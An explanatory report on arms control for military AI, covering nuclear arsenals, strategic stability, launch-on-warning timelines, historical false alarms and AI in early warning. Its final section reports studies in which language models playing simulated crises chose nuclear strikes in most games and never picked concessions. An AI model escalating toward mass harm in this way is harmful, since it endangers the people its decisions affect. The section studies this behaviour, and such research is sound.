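# Arms control for autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear early warning: what the great powers could agree, and how it could be checked

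## What would be controlled, and what is strategic stability?

In arms control, rivals agree to limit their weapons or how they use them. Agreements can cap numbers, ban weapons, require advance notice of tests, or let each side inspect the other's bases. For most of its modern history, arms control dealt with objects that a person could count, such as missiles, bombers and submarines. Military artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to control this way because much of what matters about it is software. An update can change how a drone or a radar behaves without changing how it looks from outside.

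Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, wrote in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the United States, Russia and China are racing to bring AI into both their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems. The Pentagon calls the goal "decision advantage", which means handling more information more quickly in a crisis or a war. Whether adopting AI makes nuclear war more likely depends a good deal on the three countries' existing nuclear forces.

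### Three unequal arsenals

Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives these estimates for January 2026:

| | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

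Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes warheads in storage that a state could still use, and the inventory also includes retired ones awaiting dismantling. The Chinese figure of 34 is the least certain in the table. Kristensen and Korda based it partly on what US officials told them in private, and attach considerable uncertainty to it.

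Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads. China's stockpile is roughly a seventh of Russia's but is growing faster than any other country's. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the press release for its yearbook, notes that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of either rival's present stockpile. However, Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the three countries nuclear peers, which fits their launcher counts better than their warhead counts.

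### Strategic stability

Strategic stability combines crisis stability, in which no nuclear power gains by striking first, and arms-race stability, in which none feels driven to build up its arsenal. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, traces this two-part definition to Edward Warner, a US defence official, and considers it one of the narrowest. The definition is close to the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), in which Washington and Moscow undertook to seek agreements that would "improve survivability" and "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike".

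Strategic stability depends heavily on survivability. Suppose one country keeps all its missiles where its rival could destroy them in a single attack. In a bad crisis, the rival is tempted to do so. The first country knows this, so it has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles, and the rival knows that too. War could follow even if neither government wants it. If the missiles are instead on submarines that nobody can find, the rival gains nothing by striking first, and the owner can wait to see what is happening. A force that can survive an attack and retaliate is called a second-strike force. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability*, by 1969, when US-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear forces began, the "gold standard" of stability was for both sides to have a second-strike force large enough that striking first would not be worthwhile.

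Arms-race stability is different from crisis stability, and a step that improves one can weaken the other. For decades, China stored its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, so an attacker could imagine destroying the force before crews had assembled it. Kristensen and Korda think that China may now keep a few warheads with its operational forces, and that the purpose, together with an early-warning system still under development, appears to be a stronger second strike. That probably helps crisis stability, because a rival with less hope of disarming China has less reason to try. But SIPRI reports that nuclear advocates in the United States, reacting to China's deployments, want to put more warheads on existing launchers, reactivate empty ones and add shorter-range weapons. So a step that may make a crisis more stable is also contributing to a build-up, although this is an inference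 from the two observations and not SIPRI's own conclusion. The benefit in a crisis would also shrink if China came to rely on launch on warning, which means firing after it detects an attack but before the attack lands.

Building more warheads has the same double effect. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker expects to destroy 95% of the enemy's warheads. Ten would survive if the enemy had 200, and thirty if it had 600. The threefold increase in expected retaliation ought to discourage an attack, but the attacker's planners will notice the 400 additional warheads that could land on their country.

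Not everyone accepts this narrow definition. The Russian analyst Trenin (2019), in *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*, argued that the 1990 formula needed updating and that a new one should address how to prevent military confrontation between nuclear powers. New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* argues for a broader definition from the American side. This view has some merit, because a war between nuclear powers could easily start over something unrelated to missile counts. But under a broad definition almost any quarrel counts as a threat to stability, which makes it hard to say what an agreement would have to fix. The narrow definition at least lets people ask whether a new weapon or piece of software gives anyone a reason to shoot first or to build more.

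The concept also contains an older tension. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Thomas Schelling, the economist whose name became attached to the idea of stability through mutual vulnerability, observes that the United States pursued stability and coercion at the same time. Coercion works by making the other side believe that things might get out of hand, which is what stability is supposed to prevent.

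### Three different things to control

People who call for limits on "military AI" may mean any of three things, and a rule written for one may not cover the others.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, describes such weapons as picking and engaging targets by processing sensor data. For example, a crew might send a drone towards a stretch of road, where it compares its camera images with a stored description of a tank and dives at whatever matches. The usual worries are unlawful killing, indiscriminate attack and the difficulty of holding anybody responsible. Such weapons affect the nuclear balance mainly when they are used against nuclear forces or the systems that control those forces.

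Those systems are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, and include the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. Early warning is the part of NC3 that detects and assesses missile launches, mainly with satellites and radars. AI in early warning might classify a flash on an infrared image as a missile or a fire, or estimate where a missile is heading. It does not fire weapons itself, so its errors do harm when people believe them and act on them.

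AI could also be used in the nuclear decision and launch. Its role could range from drawing up a list of possible responses for a president to authorising or sending the launch order by itself. Automating the order gets most of the public attention, and Perry World House remarks that governments have found this relatively easy to disavow, though they have yet to make formal commitments against it.

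Outsiders don't really know how much AI is in any of these nuclear systems today. Kristensen and Korda say that AI clearly contributes to many NC3 systems, but that it is assumed to do mainly support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and to have no part in launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. This assumption concerns some of the most secret systems that states possess, and it describes only the present.

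In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported from the White House account. A government could honour that wording while letting software produce the warning, judge its reliability and write the options from which the leader chose. The pledge also does not cover autonomous drones.

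### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Human control is the requirement that a person make, or be able to stop, a decision to use force. Exactly what this requires is disputed, and the metaphor of the "loop" obscures much of the disagreement. The loop is the cycle of finding a target, deciding what to do about it and acting.

The drone over the road could operate in three ways. With a human in the loop, it finds a tank, sends back a picture and attacks only if an operator approves. With a human on the loop, it signals that it will attack in ten seconds and goes ahead unless the operator cancels. With the human out of the loop, it attacks and nobody can step in. The practical difference between the first two is that if the operator does nothing, the drone attacks only when the human is on the loop. A drone with a supervisor on the loop therefore still fits the definition of an autonomous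 weapon, at least on a plain reading, because it needs no further input to strike. If the enemy jams the radio link, the supervisor can no longer cancel the attack, so the human is out of the loop even though the software hasn't changed.

Even the strict-sounding term "in the loop" covers very different practices. One officer in the loop may have twenty minutes, access to the raw radar data, a colleague to argue with and the ability to say no without ending their career, while another may have fifteen seconds and a screen with a red box and a button. The second officer is much more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. A head of state choosing from options that software has already narrowed down is similarly exposed, and Kimball expects such menus to leave out the more inventive human solutions.

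He concludes in Arms Control Today that the human-in-the-loop principle is necessary but insufficient, because it has no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms and the nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each would put it into practice. That seems right, since three governments could all agree to the phrase and mean different procedures by it. A useful rule would have to specify how long the person has to respond, what that person can see apart from the machine's conclusion, and what the system does if no response comes.

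### The tools of arms control

The simplest tool is a numerical limit. New START, the treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers, meaning long-range missiles and bombers. It also capped launchers at 800 in total, loaded or empty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that without this second cap, either country could have kept a reserve of empty launchers and loaded them quickly.

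A ban is a limit set at zero. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

A rule of conduct governs what people do with hardware without limiting the hardware itself. "Only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons" is one such rule. Notification is more modest still, since each side only tells the other something in advance, such as the date of a missile test. It is the standard example of a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces misreading without limiting forces. Inspection means sending people to look. It supports the other tools, as do national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors.

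New START combined several of these, with limits, data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections. It is unclear how much of this combination would work for AI. A limit needs something to count, and nobody has proposed a sensible unit for "AI in early warning". Bans and restrictions make more sense for autonomous weapons, which are at least physical objects. For the nuclear uses, rules of conduct and information exchanges look like the natural starting point, but compliance with them is also the hardest for outsiders to verify.

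Any of these tools can come in a treaty or a political declaration. A treaty legally binds a state, usually after ratification at home, and sets out how a party may leave, while a declaration records what leaders say they intend. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a political declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Geneva conference that closed two days later put off the choice between the two forms. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that experts have two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding.

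The two forms are less distinct in practice than in law, as the last years of New START show. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the caps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia then stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. New START was still legally a treaty, but it worked rather like a pair of promises. Both countries seem to have more or less kept them. The State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it thought Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead cap during parts of 2024.

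New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists notes that strategic nuclear weapons are now without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, without verification, but Washington never formally answered. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament six days after the expiry that Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The Trump administration wants a new treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and addresses China's build-up. China's disarmament ambassador replied that China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage" and that the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals first.

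The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed forces quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load stored weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks and add some 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. If both countries filled every launcher, which the Federation thinks highly unlikely, their deployed forces could nearly double. Their forces have also become harder to track from outside. Kristensen and Korda put about 1,596 Russian warheads on ballistic missiles in January 2026, slightly more than New START allowed for missiles and bombers together. This outside estimate has a margin of error, so it does not establish a breach, and the official declarations that might once have settled the question no longer exist.

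## How does a missile warning reach a leader, and what would AI change?

A Russian intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach the United States. In that time, US sensors have to detect it, officers have to judge whether the detection is real, and the president has to decide whether to fire back. Any AI in early warning would operate during that half-hour or shortly before launch.

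### The US chain, minute by minute

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of US launch procedures, published an unusually detailed timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), counting the minutes from the launch of a Russian missile. He reconstructed it as an outsider, so the times are approximate.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missile's exhaust and alert several command centres |
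| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
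| 17–20 | The president chooses and proves their identity, and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

The satellites detect heat, so they track a missile best while its motors burn, in the first four to seven minutes of flight. Radars bounce radio waves off the missile itself, but can detect it only after it rises above the horizon. The warning teams at Strategic Command (which runs US nuclear forces) and NORAD (the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack) therefore have to state their confidence when only the satellites have detected anything.

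The president alone decides. The Congressional Research Service (2024) cites a 2021 memo in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, described himself as part of the "chain of communication" but not of the chain of command. Advisers on the conference call only listen unless the president asks for their views, according to Blair, and some don't join in time. The resulting order is half the length of a tweet. Errors can occur at this stage too. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

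In the table, the president seems to have seven minutes to think. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. Part of the difference may come from how much confirmation the president wants. On Blair's timeline, a president who waited until minute 15 for radar confirmation would have two minutes left.

Submarines can shorten this whole timeline because they can fire from much closer. One US radar system of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of submarine launches off the coast, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Postol (2022) estimated that Russian leaders would have seven or eight minutes of radar warning against American submarine missiles, a quarter to a third of what US leaders have.

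### Launch on warning

Blair's schedule is rushed because of the land-based missiles, which sit in silos whose locations Russia knows. The president has to fire them before the warheads arrive or risk losing them. This is launch on warning, which the US government calls "launch under attack". Lewis points out that nobody can countermand the order afterwards if the alarm turns out to be false. US submarines don't face the same deadline. In Blair's timeline, they start firing between minutes 35 and 40, after Russian warheads have begun to land.

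Launch on warning became more practical as sensors improved. According to the National Security Archive, the radars of the early 1960s gave fifteen minutes' notice, which made a rudimentary version possible. Satellites later raised the notice to between 25 and 30 minutes. The missiles were quick enough, since a 1975 RAND report estimated that a Minuteman would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The option entered official war plans during the Carter and Reagan administrations, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which has also published insiders' objections to it.

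The main protection against acting on a false warning is to check it with two kinds of sensor that fail for different reasons. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. In 1960, a US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and triggered a warning of a missile attack. An infrared satellite would not have triggered the same warning, because it detects rocket exhaust and the moon has none. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm from an infrared satellite, but a radar detects solid objects and would find none there.

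Confirming a warning with a second kind of sensor also takes time. A president who acts at minute ten has data from only one kind, and waiting for the second leaves very little time to do anything else.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. Staff had been testing software that simulated one, and the simulation got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. After a four-month board review, which NORAD (1980) likened to an aircraft accident investigation, NORAD's commander still wasn't sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the false alarm. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds.

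Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, learned of the reported attack by telephone at three in the morning. His military assistant, William Odom, first reported about 250 missiles, then 2,200. According to Robert Gates, who worked for Brzezinski, Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

Those other systems stopped the alarm. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays an explanation from the defence secretary, Harold Brown. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and detected none. Brown wrote that officers at other command centres noticed such contradictions within a minute, and that a conference rejected the warning in under six minutes. But according to the headline of another National Security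 Archive collection, NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Brown was responsible for the system he was reassuring the president about. During the alarm, ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board.

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". His worry was reasonable, because the precautions one country takes during a false alarm can look to the other like preparations for an attack. The two countries had signed an agreement on nuclear accidents eight years earlier.

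The false alarms of 1980 came from a fault in a minicomputer that turned NORAD's data into messages for other command centres. The minicomputer should have sent zeros when there was nothing to report, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, explains that the machine began inserting 2s at random. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 that had supposedly already landed. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

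NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, stayed clear. The displays at the command centres also included data directly from the sensors, and this was blank. Brown wrote that the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start, but they escalated the conference anyway and took 32 minutes to close it. Three days later the same fault got past a software fix meant to catch it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers blamed a 46-cent chip, although Brown later told Carter that they couldn't make it fail again.

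In the Soviet case, the false warning came from the sensor itself. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. The computer reported one American launch, and eventually five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. They infer that high clouds reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep sunlight out, but close to the equinox that angle let it in.

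Petrov judged the alarm false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. He may have prevented a war, but this is less certain than the popular story implies, because his centre was only one step in the chain and the General Staff may have been receiving the same warnings. His reasoning was good, but it depended on an assumption about American strategy that he could not have got from any sensor.

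In January 1995 Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Its flight resembled that of an American submarine missile. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) notes that the message never reached the radar crew. Officers tracked the rocket until they could see that it was no threat to Russia.

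Accounts differ on how far up the alarm went. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the warning reached Yeltsin during the incident and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. He rates the danger at 3 out of 10. Western accounts that call the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age rely largely on the briefcase story, so Podvig's doubts weaken them considerably.

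### What is one alarm worth?

How far a leader should believe an alarm depends on the sensor and also on how likely an attack was beforehand. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. The sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. By Bayes' rule:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01

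In ten million days, there would be 100 attacks. The sensor would catch 99 of them, but it would also give about 10,000 false alarms. So only about 1% of its roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, even though it catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm only about once every 1,000 days.

A second sensor with the same error rates that fails independently of the first would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but repeat only 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. When both sensors sound, the chance of a real attack would be 98 in 108, or about 91%.

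Suppose instead that both sensors run their data through the same software, and that the second repeats half of the first's false alarms, or 5,000 of them. The chance of a real attack when both sensors sound the alarm is then 98 in 5,098, or about 2%. The leader still sees two sensors agreeing, but their agreement is very weak evidence of an attack.

The political situation matters just as much. In a crisis where the chance of attack on a given day is 1 in 100, a single alarm from the same sensor means about a 91% chance of a real attack.

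By the same arithmetic, if one sensor raises an alarm and an independent sensor shows nothing, the chance of attack is about 0.01% on an ordinary day and about 9% in the crisis. Contradictory sensor data helped officers dismiss the alarms of 1979 and 1980, but it would be much less reassuring if leaders already expected a war.

### Where AI could enter the chain

Besides classifying what the satellite sees, AI could combine the satellite's track of the missile with radar data, a step called sensor fusion. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, wants more fusion of space-based sensors and intelligence, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also sees a use for AI in decision-support and wargaming tools that help leaders compare options.

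AI could also be used for cyber defence, which is probably its least controversial use. A program that monitors a warning network for intruders or corrupted messages doesn't have to determine whether a war has started, but it could still do harm if it cut off a working sensor.

Using AI to predict launches is more troubling. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles before they take off. It infers from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements that the US military is increasingly using AI to predict launches. There is no exhaust plume or radar echo to confirm such a prediction. A false prediction of an attack this week would also affect the earlier calculation, because it would make leaders more likely to believe every later alarm.

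Missile warning is difficult for machine learning because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Engineers can train a classifier on missile tests, space launches and simulations, but they can't test it on a real attack. False alarms are better documented. Forden and colleagues note that Russia has built up a useful database of natural phenomena since 1983. Still, a low false-alarm rate takes a long time to prove. By a standard rule of thumb, it takes 3,000 days without a false alarm, or about eight years, to be 95% confident that the daily rate is below 1 in 1,000. For 1 in 10,000, it takes about 82 years. Engineers can speed this up by running old recordings through new software, but that doesn't test the software on conditions that haven't occurred before.

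Unfamiliar inputs are a related danger. The sunlight of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 were unusual things that looked like familiar threats. A classifier that has to choose between "missile" and "not missile" will assign a new object to one of them, possibly with high confidence. A better design would let it label an object as unfamiliar, although recognising novelty is difficult. An enemy might also try to deceive the sensors.

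Correlated error, which cut the figure in the example from 91% to 2%, can arise even between sensors that rely on different physics if they share a classifier, training data or a fusion program. After the 1980 alarms, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which is still a sensible precaution. The fault behind those alarms happened to produce absurd displays, such as missiles shown as having landed when nobody had noticed an impact. A fusion system that sent the same plausible picture to every command centre might be harder to doubt, particularly for officers prone to automation bias.

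### The case for using it anyway

AI could also make false alarms rarer. Suppose it cut the rate in the example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 without missing more attacks. A single alarm on an ordinary day would then mean about a 9% chance of attack instead of 1%. But if both sensors used the same improved software and shared half their false alarms, two alarms together would mean only about a 16% chance, compared with 91% for the older, independent pair. So it would be better to improve the sensors separately, even if that cost more.

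Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that it is "profoundly wrong" to read the case for human control as a case against any AI in NC3. He expects large benefits in detection and early warning, but wants to keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Erin Dumbacher is more cautious. In a Foreign Affairs essay, summarised in Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, she argues that people must keep control of early warning itself until engineers can prevent AI from inventing patterns or facts. The two positions are compatible only as long as AI just adds evidence that officers have a practical way to check.

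AI might also give leaders more warning. Correll thinks it can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would. But Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* reports his concern that adversaries' AI could speed up targeting and strengthen cyberattacks, leaving less time to decide. Within the half-hour, AI could save little time, because software can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any sooner. It could perhaps take a minute or two off assessing the data and preparing the briefing. That would help if the president used the extra time to wait for the radars, but not if military planners simply came to expect a faster answer.

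Some improvements don't need AI. The GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, expected that changes to message formats and error checks would prevent a repeat of the June 1980 false alarms. A simple rule that compared each display with the raw sensor data would also have caught the fault that caused them.

### What the three countries do now

US officials and outside experts describe American use of AI differently. In March 2026, the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, though work on cybersecurity for nuclear command, control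 and communications continued. Both accounts can be true, because Strategic Command does much more than missile warning. Its head referred only to analysing large streams of data, which does not show that AI already classifies missile launches.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States made a broader promise on human control than Biden and Xi did in 2024. It promised to keep people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use, according to the text quoted by ChinaTalk. The word "informing" seems to cover early warning, though the sentence does not specify what people must do there. Correll's more recent assurance, that AI will not replace humans for key decisions, is narrower than the 2022 promise.

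Most public evidence about China's warning system comes from the US government. The Pentagon's 2025 report, as Erickson (2025) summarises it, estimates that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre in three or four minutes. Large ground radars then provide further evidence, much as in the American chain. The Pentagon calls this posture "early warning counterstrike", which is essentially launch on warning. It also judges that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles for this purpose, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). Gebara (2026), testifying to Congress for the US government, said Chinese policy was shifting in the same direction and argued that this would give Beijing new options for nuclear coercion.

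Outsiders can see a capability more easily than a policy, and China could build a capability without planning to rely on it. Fast alerts also do not show that China uses AI, since ordinary software can send a message in seconds.

Accounts of Russian practice conflict. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes launch-on-warning procedures as still in effect in 1995. Podvig told Russia Matters that the standard Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear detonations on Russian territory. His view draws on conversations with people who knew the system, but no outsider can confirm what a Russian president would do with only a few minutes of warning.

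The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, because it feared losing its leaders in those minutes. According to the National Security Archive, the system could launch a semi-automatic strike under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with political or military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then fire command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos. On this account, a launch still depended on people, though they would have had very little information and no superiors to consult. Blair was uneasy about giving so few people such power in so automated a system.

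Perimeter may also have been stabilising, because a Soviet leader who believed that retaliation would follow even after their death had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. The system also relied on detecting explosions, so a false satellite alarm should not have been enough to set it off. This second point is an inference from the reported design, and it would not hold if the sensors mistook something else for a nuclear explosion while communications were down.

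Perimeter's current status is unclear. The National Security Archive could say only that the system may have been operational as late as the early 1990s, and that Russia would have to declassify records to show how it developed. The reported conditions for a launch are simple enough for ordinary automation to check, so Perimeter's existence is not evidence that Russia has put modern AI into its nuclear command.

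## How do people and language models behave in simulated crises?

No government has had to decide whether to respond to a nuclear attack, so researchers study the decision through games and experiments. The players used to be people, but many are now large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which are cheap to run and generate written reasons for every move.

### The King's College London games

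Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the experiment that has attracted the most attention. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. The two fictional countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army.

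On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, 11 diplomatic, economic or conventional military actions, and ten nuclear ones. Each action had a score, which for the nuclear ones ran from 125 points for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to 1,000 for attacking the enemy's capital and cities. The models received the descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

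News reports used the figure 95% to mean different things. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied it to threats in the headline and to "tactical nuclear use" in a quotation from Payne. In the paper, both sides at least hinted at using nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and in 95% at least one side reached 450 points, the rung for a limited nuclear strike on a military target. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported the second figure as a nuclear detonation in 20 of 21 matches.

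Payne counted every move at 450 points or above as tactical nuclear use, but the rungs at 850 and 950 describe threats against cities and preparations for a final strike. A player that jumped straight to 850 would therefore count as having used a tactical weapon without firing one. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before either side had crossed the 450 line, so the number of games with an actual strike may be lower than 20. The one game that stayed below 450 was GPT-5.2 against itself, which lasted 40 turns.

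Payne's results for each model, as shares of its 14 appearances, are:

| | 125 or more | 450 or more | 850 or more | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Counting nuclear use by game also makes it look more routine than counting it by move. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, even the most aggressive model reached 450 points in at most 11% of its moves. An average game had about 31 moves. If each move had an independent 10% chance of reaching 450, about 96% of games (1 − 0.9³¹) would include at least one such move, though real moves aren't independent. A single nuclear strike in a real crisis would be a catastrophe, but the 95% figure doesn't mean that the models chose nuclear weapons at every opportunity.

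### How much did the rules decide?

The scoring favoured escalation. The side on the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright. The victory conditions included no penalty for casualties. No model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", and it may well be, but any player that wanted to win under these rules had good reason to avoid concessions.

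The program also added accidents. Whenever a player chose a nuclear rung, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would push the move one to three rungs higher, never lower. By the LessWrong post's count, there were 46 such accidents, and they caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one case and 725 in the other, so both of its entries in the last column of the table are accidents. Only Gemini chose an all-out attack. Payne reports this, but he also writes that GPT "proved willing" to reach the top rung. The post's objection to that wording is right.

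Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. Nine open-ended games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. Half of these 12 ended in an outright win well before the deadline. GPT-5.2 reached 450 points in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. If those nine cases had fallen at random among 14 independent appearances, a split this lopsided would occur about three times in 1,000.

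Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also used different stories from those without. One told both leaders that the enemy might launch within hours and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Another warned of the regime's destruction and added that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the stories. Running each story with and without a deadline would separate them better.

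The rules can't fully explain the models' behavior, since all three played under the same ones and behaved differently. Payne suspects that human feedback during training gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that gave way when defeat looked certain, though he has no access to its training details. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the training data instead. Published work on nuclear strategy contains a lot about threats, resolve and coercion, but relatively little about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn from the threats but not the private doubts. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie offer it as an informed guess.

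Payne's paper is a preprint, and he accepts that 21 games are too few for robust statistics. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a post by the independent blogger skyresearch, estimates that the whole tournament cost less than $30 in model fees. The post is polemical and miscounts some of the games, but even if the true cost was several times higher, other researchers could easily afford a much larger replication. They would also need newer models, since all three of Payne's are now out of date.

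### Earlier and later experiments

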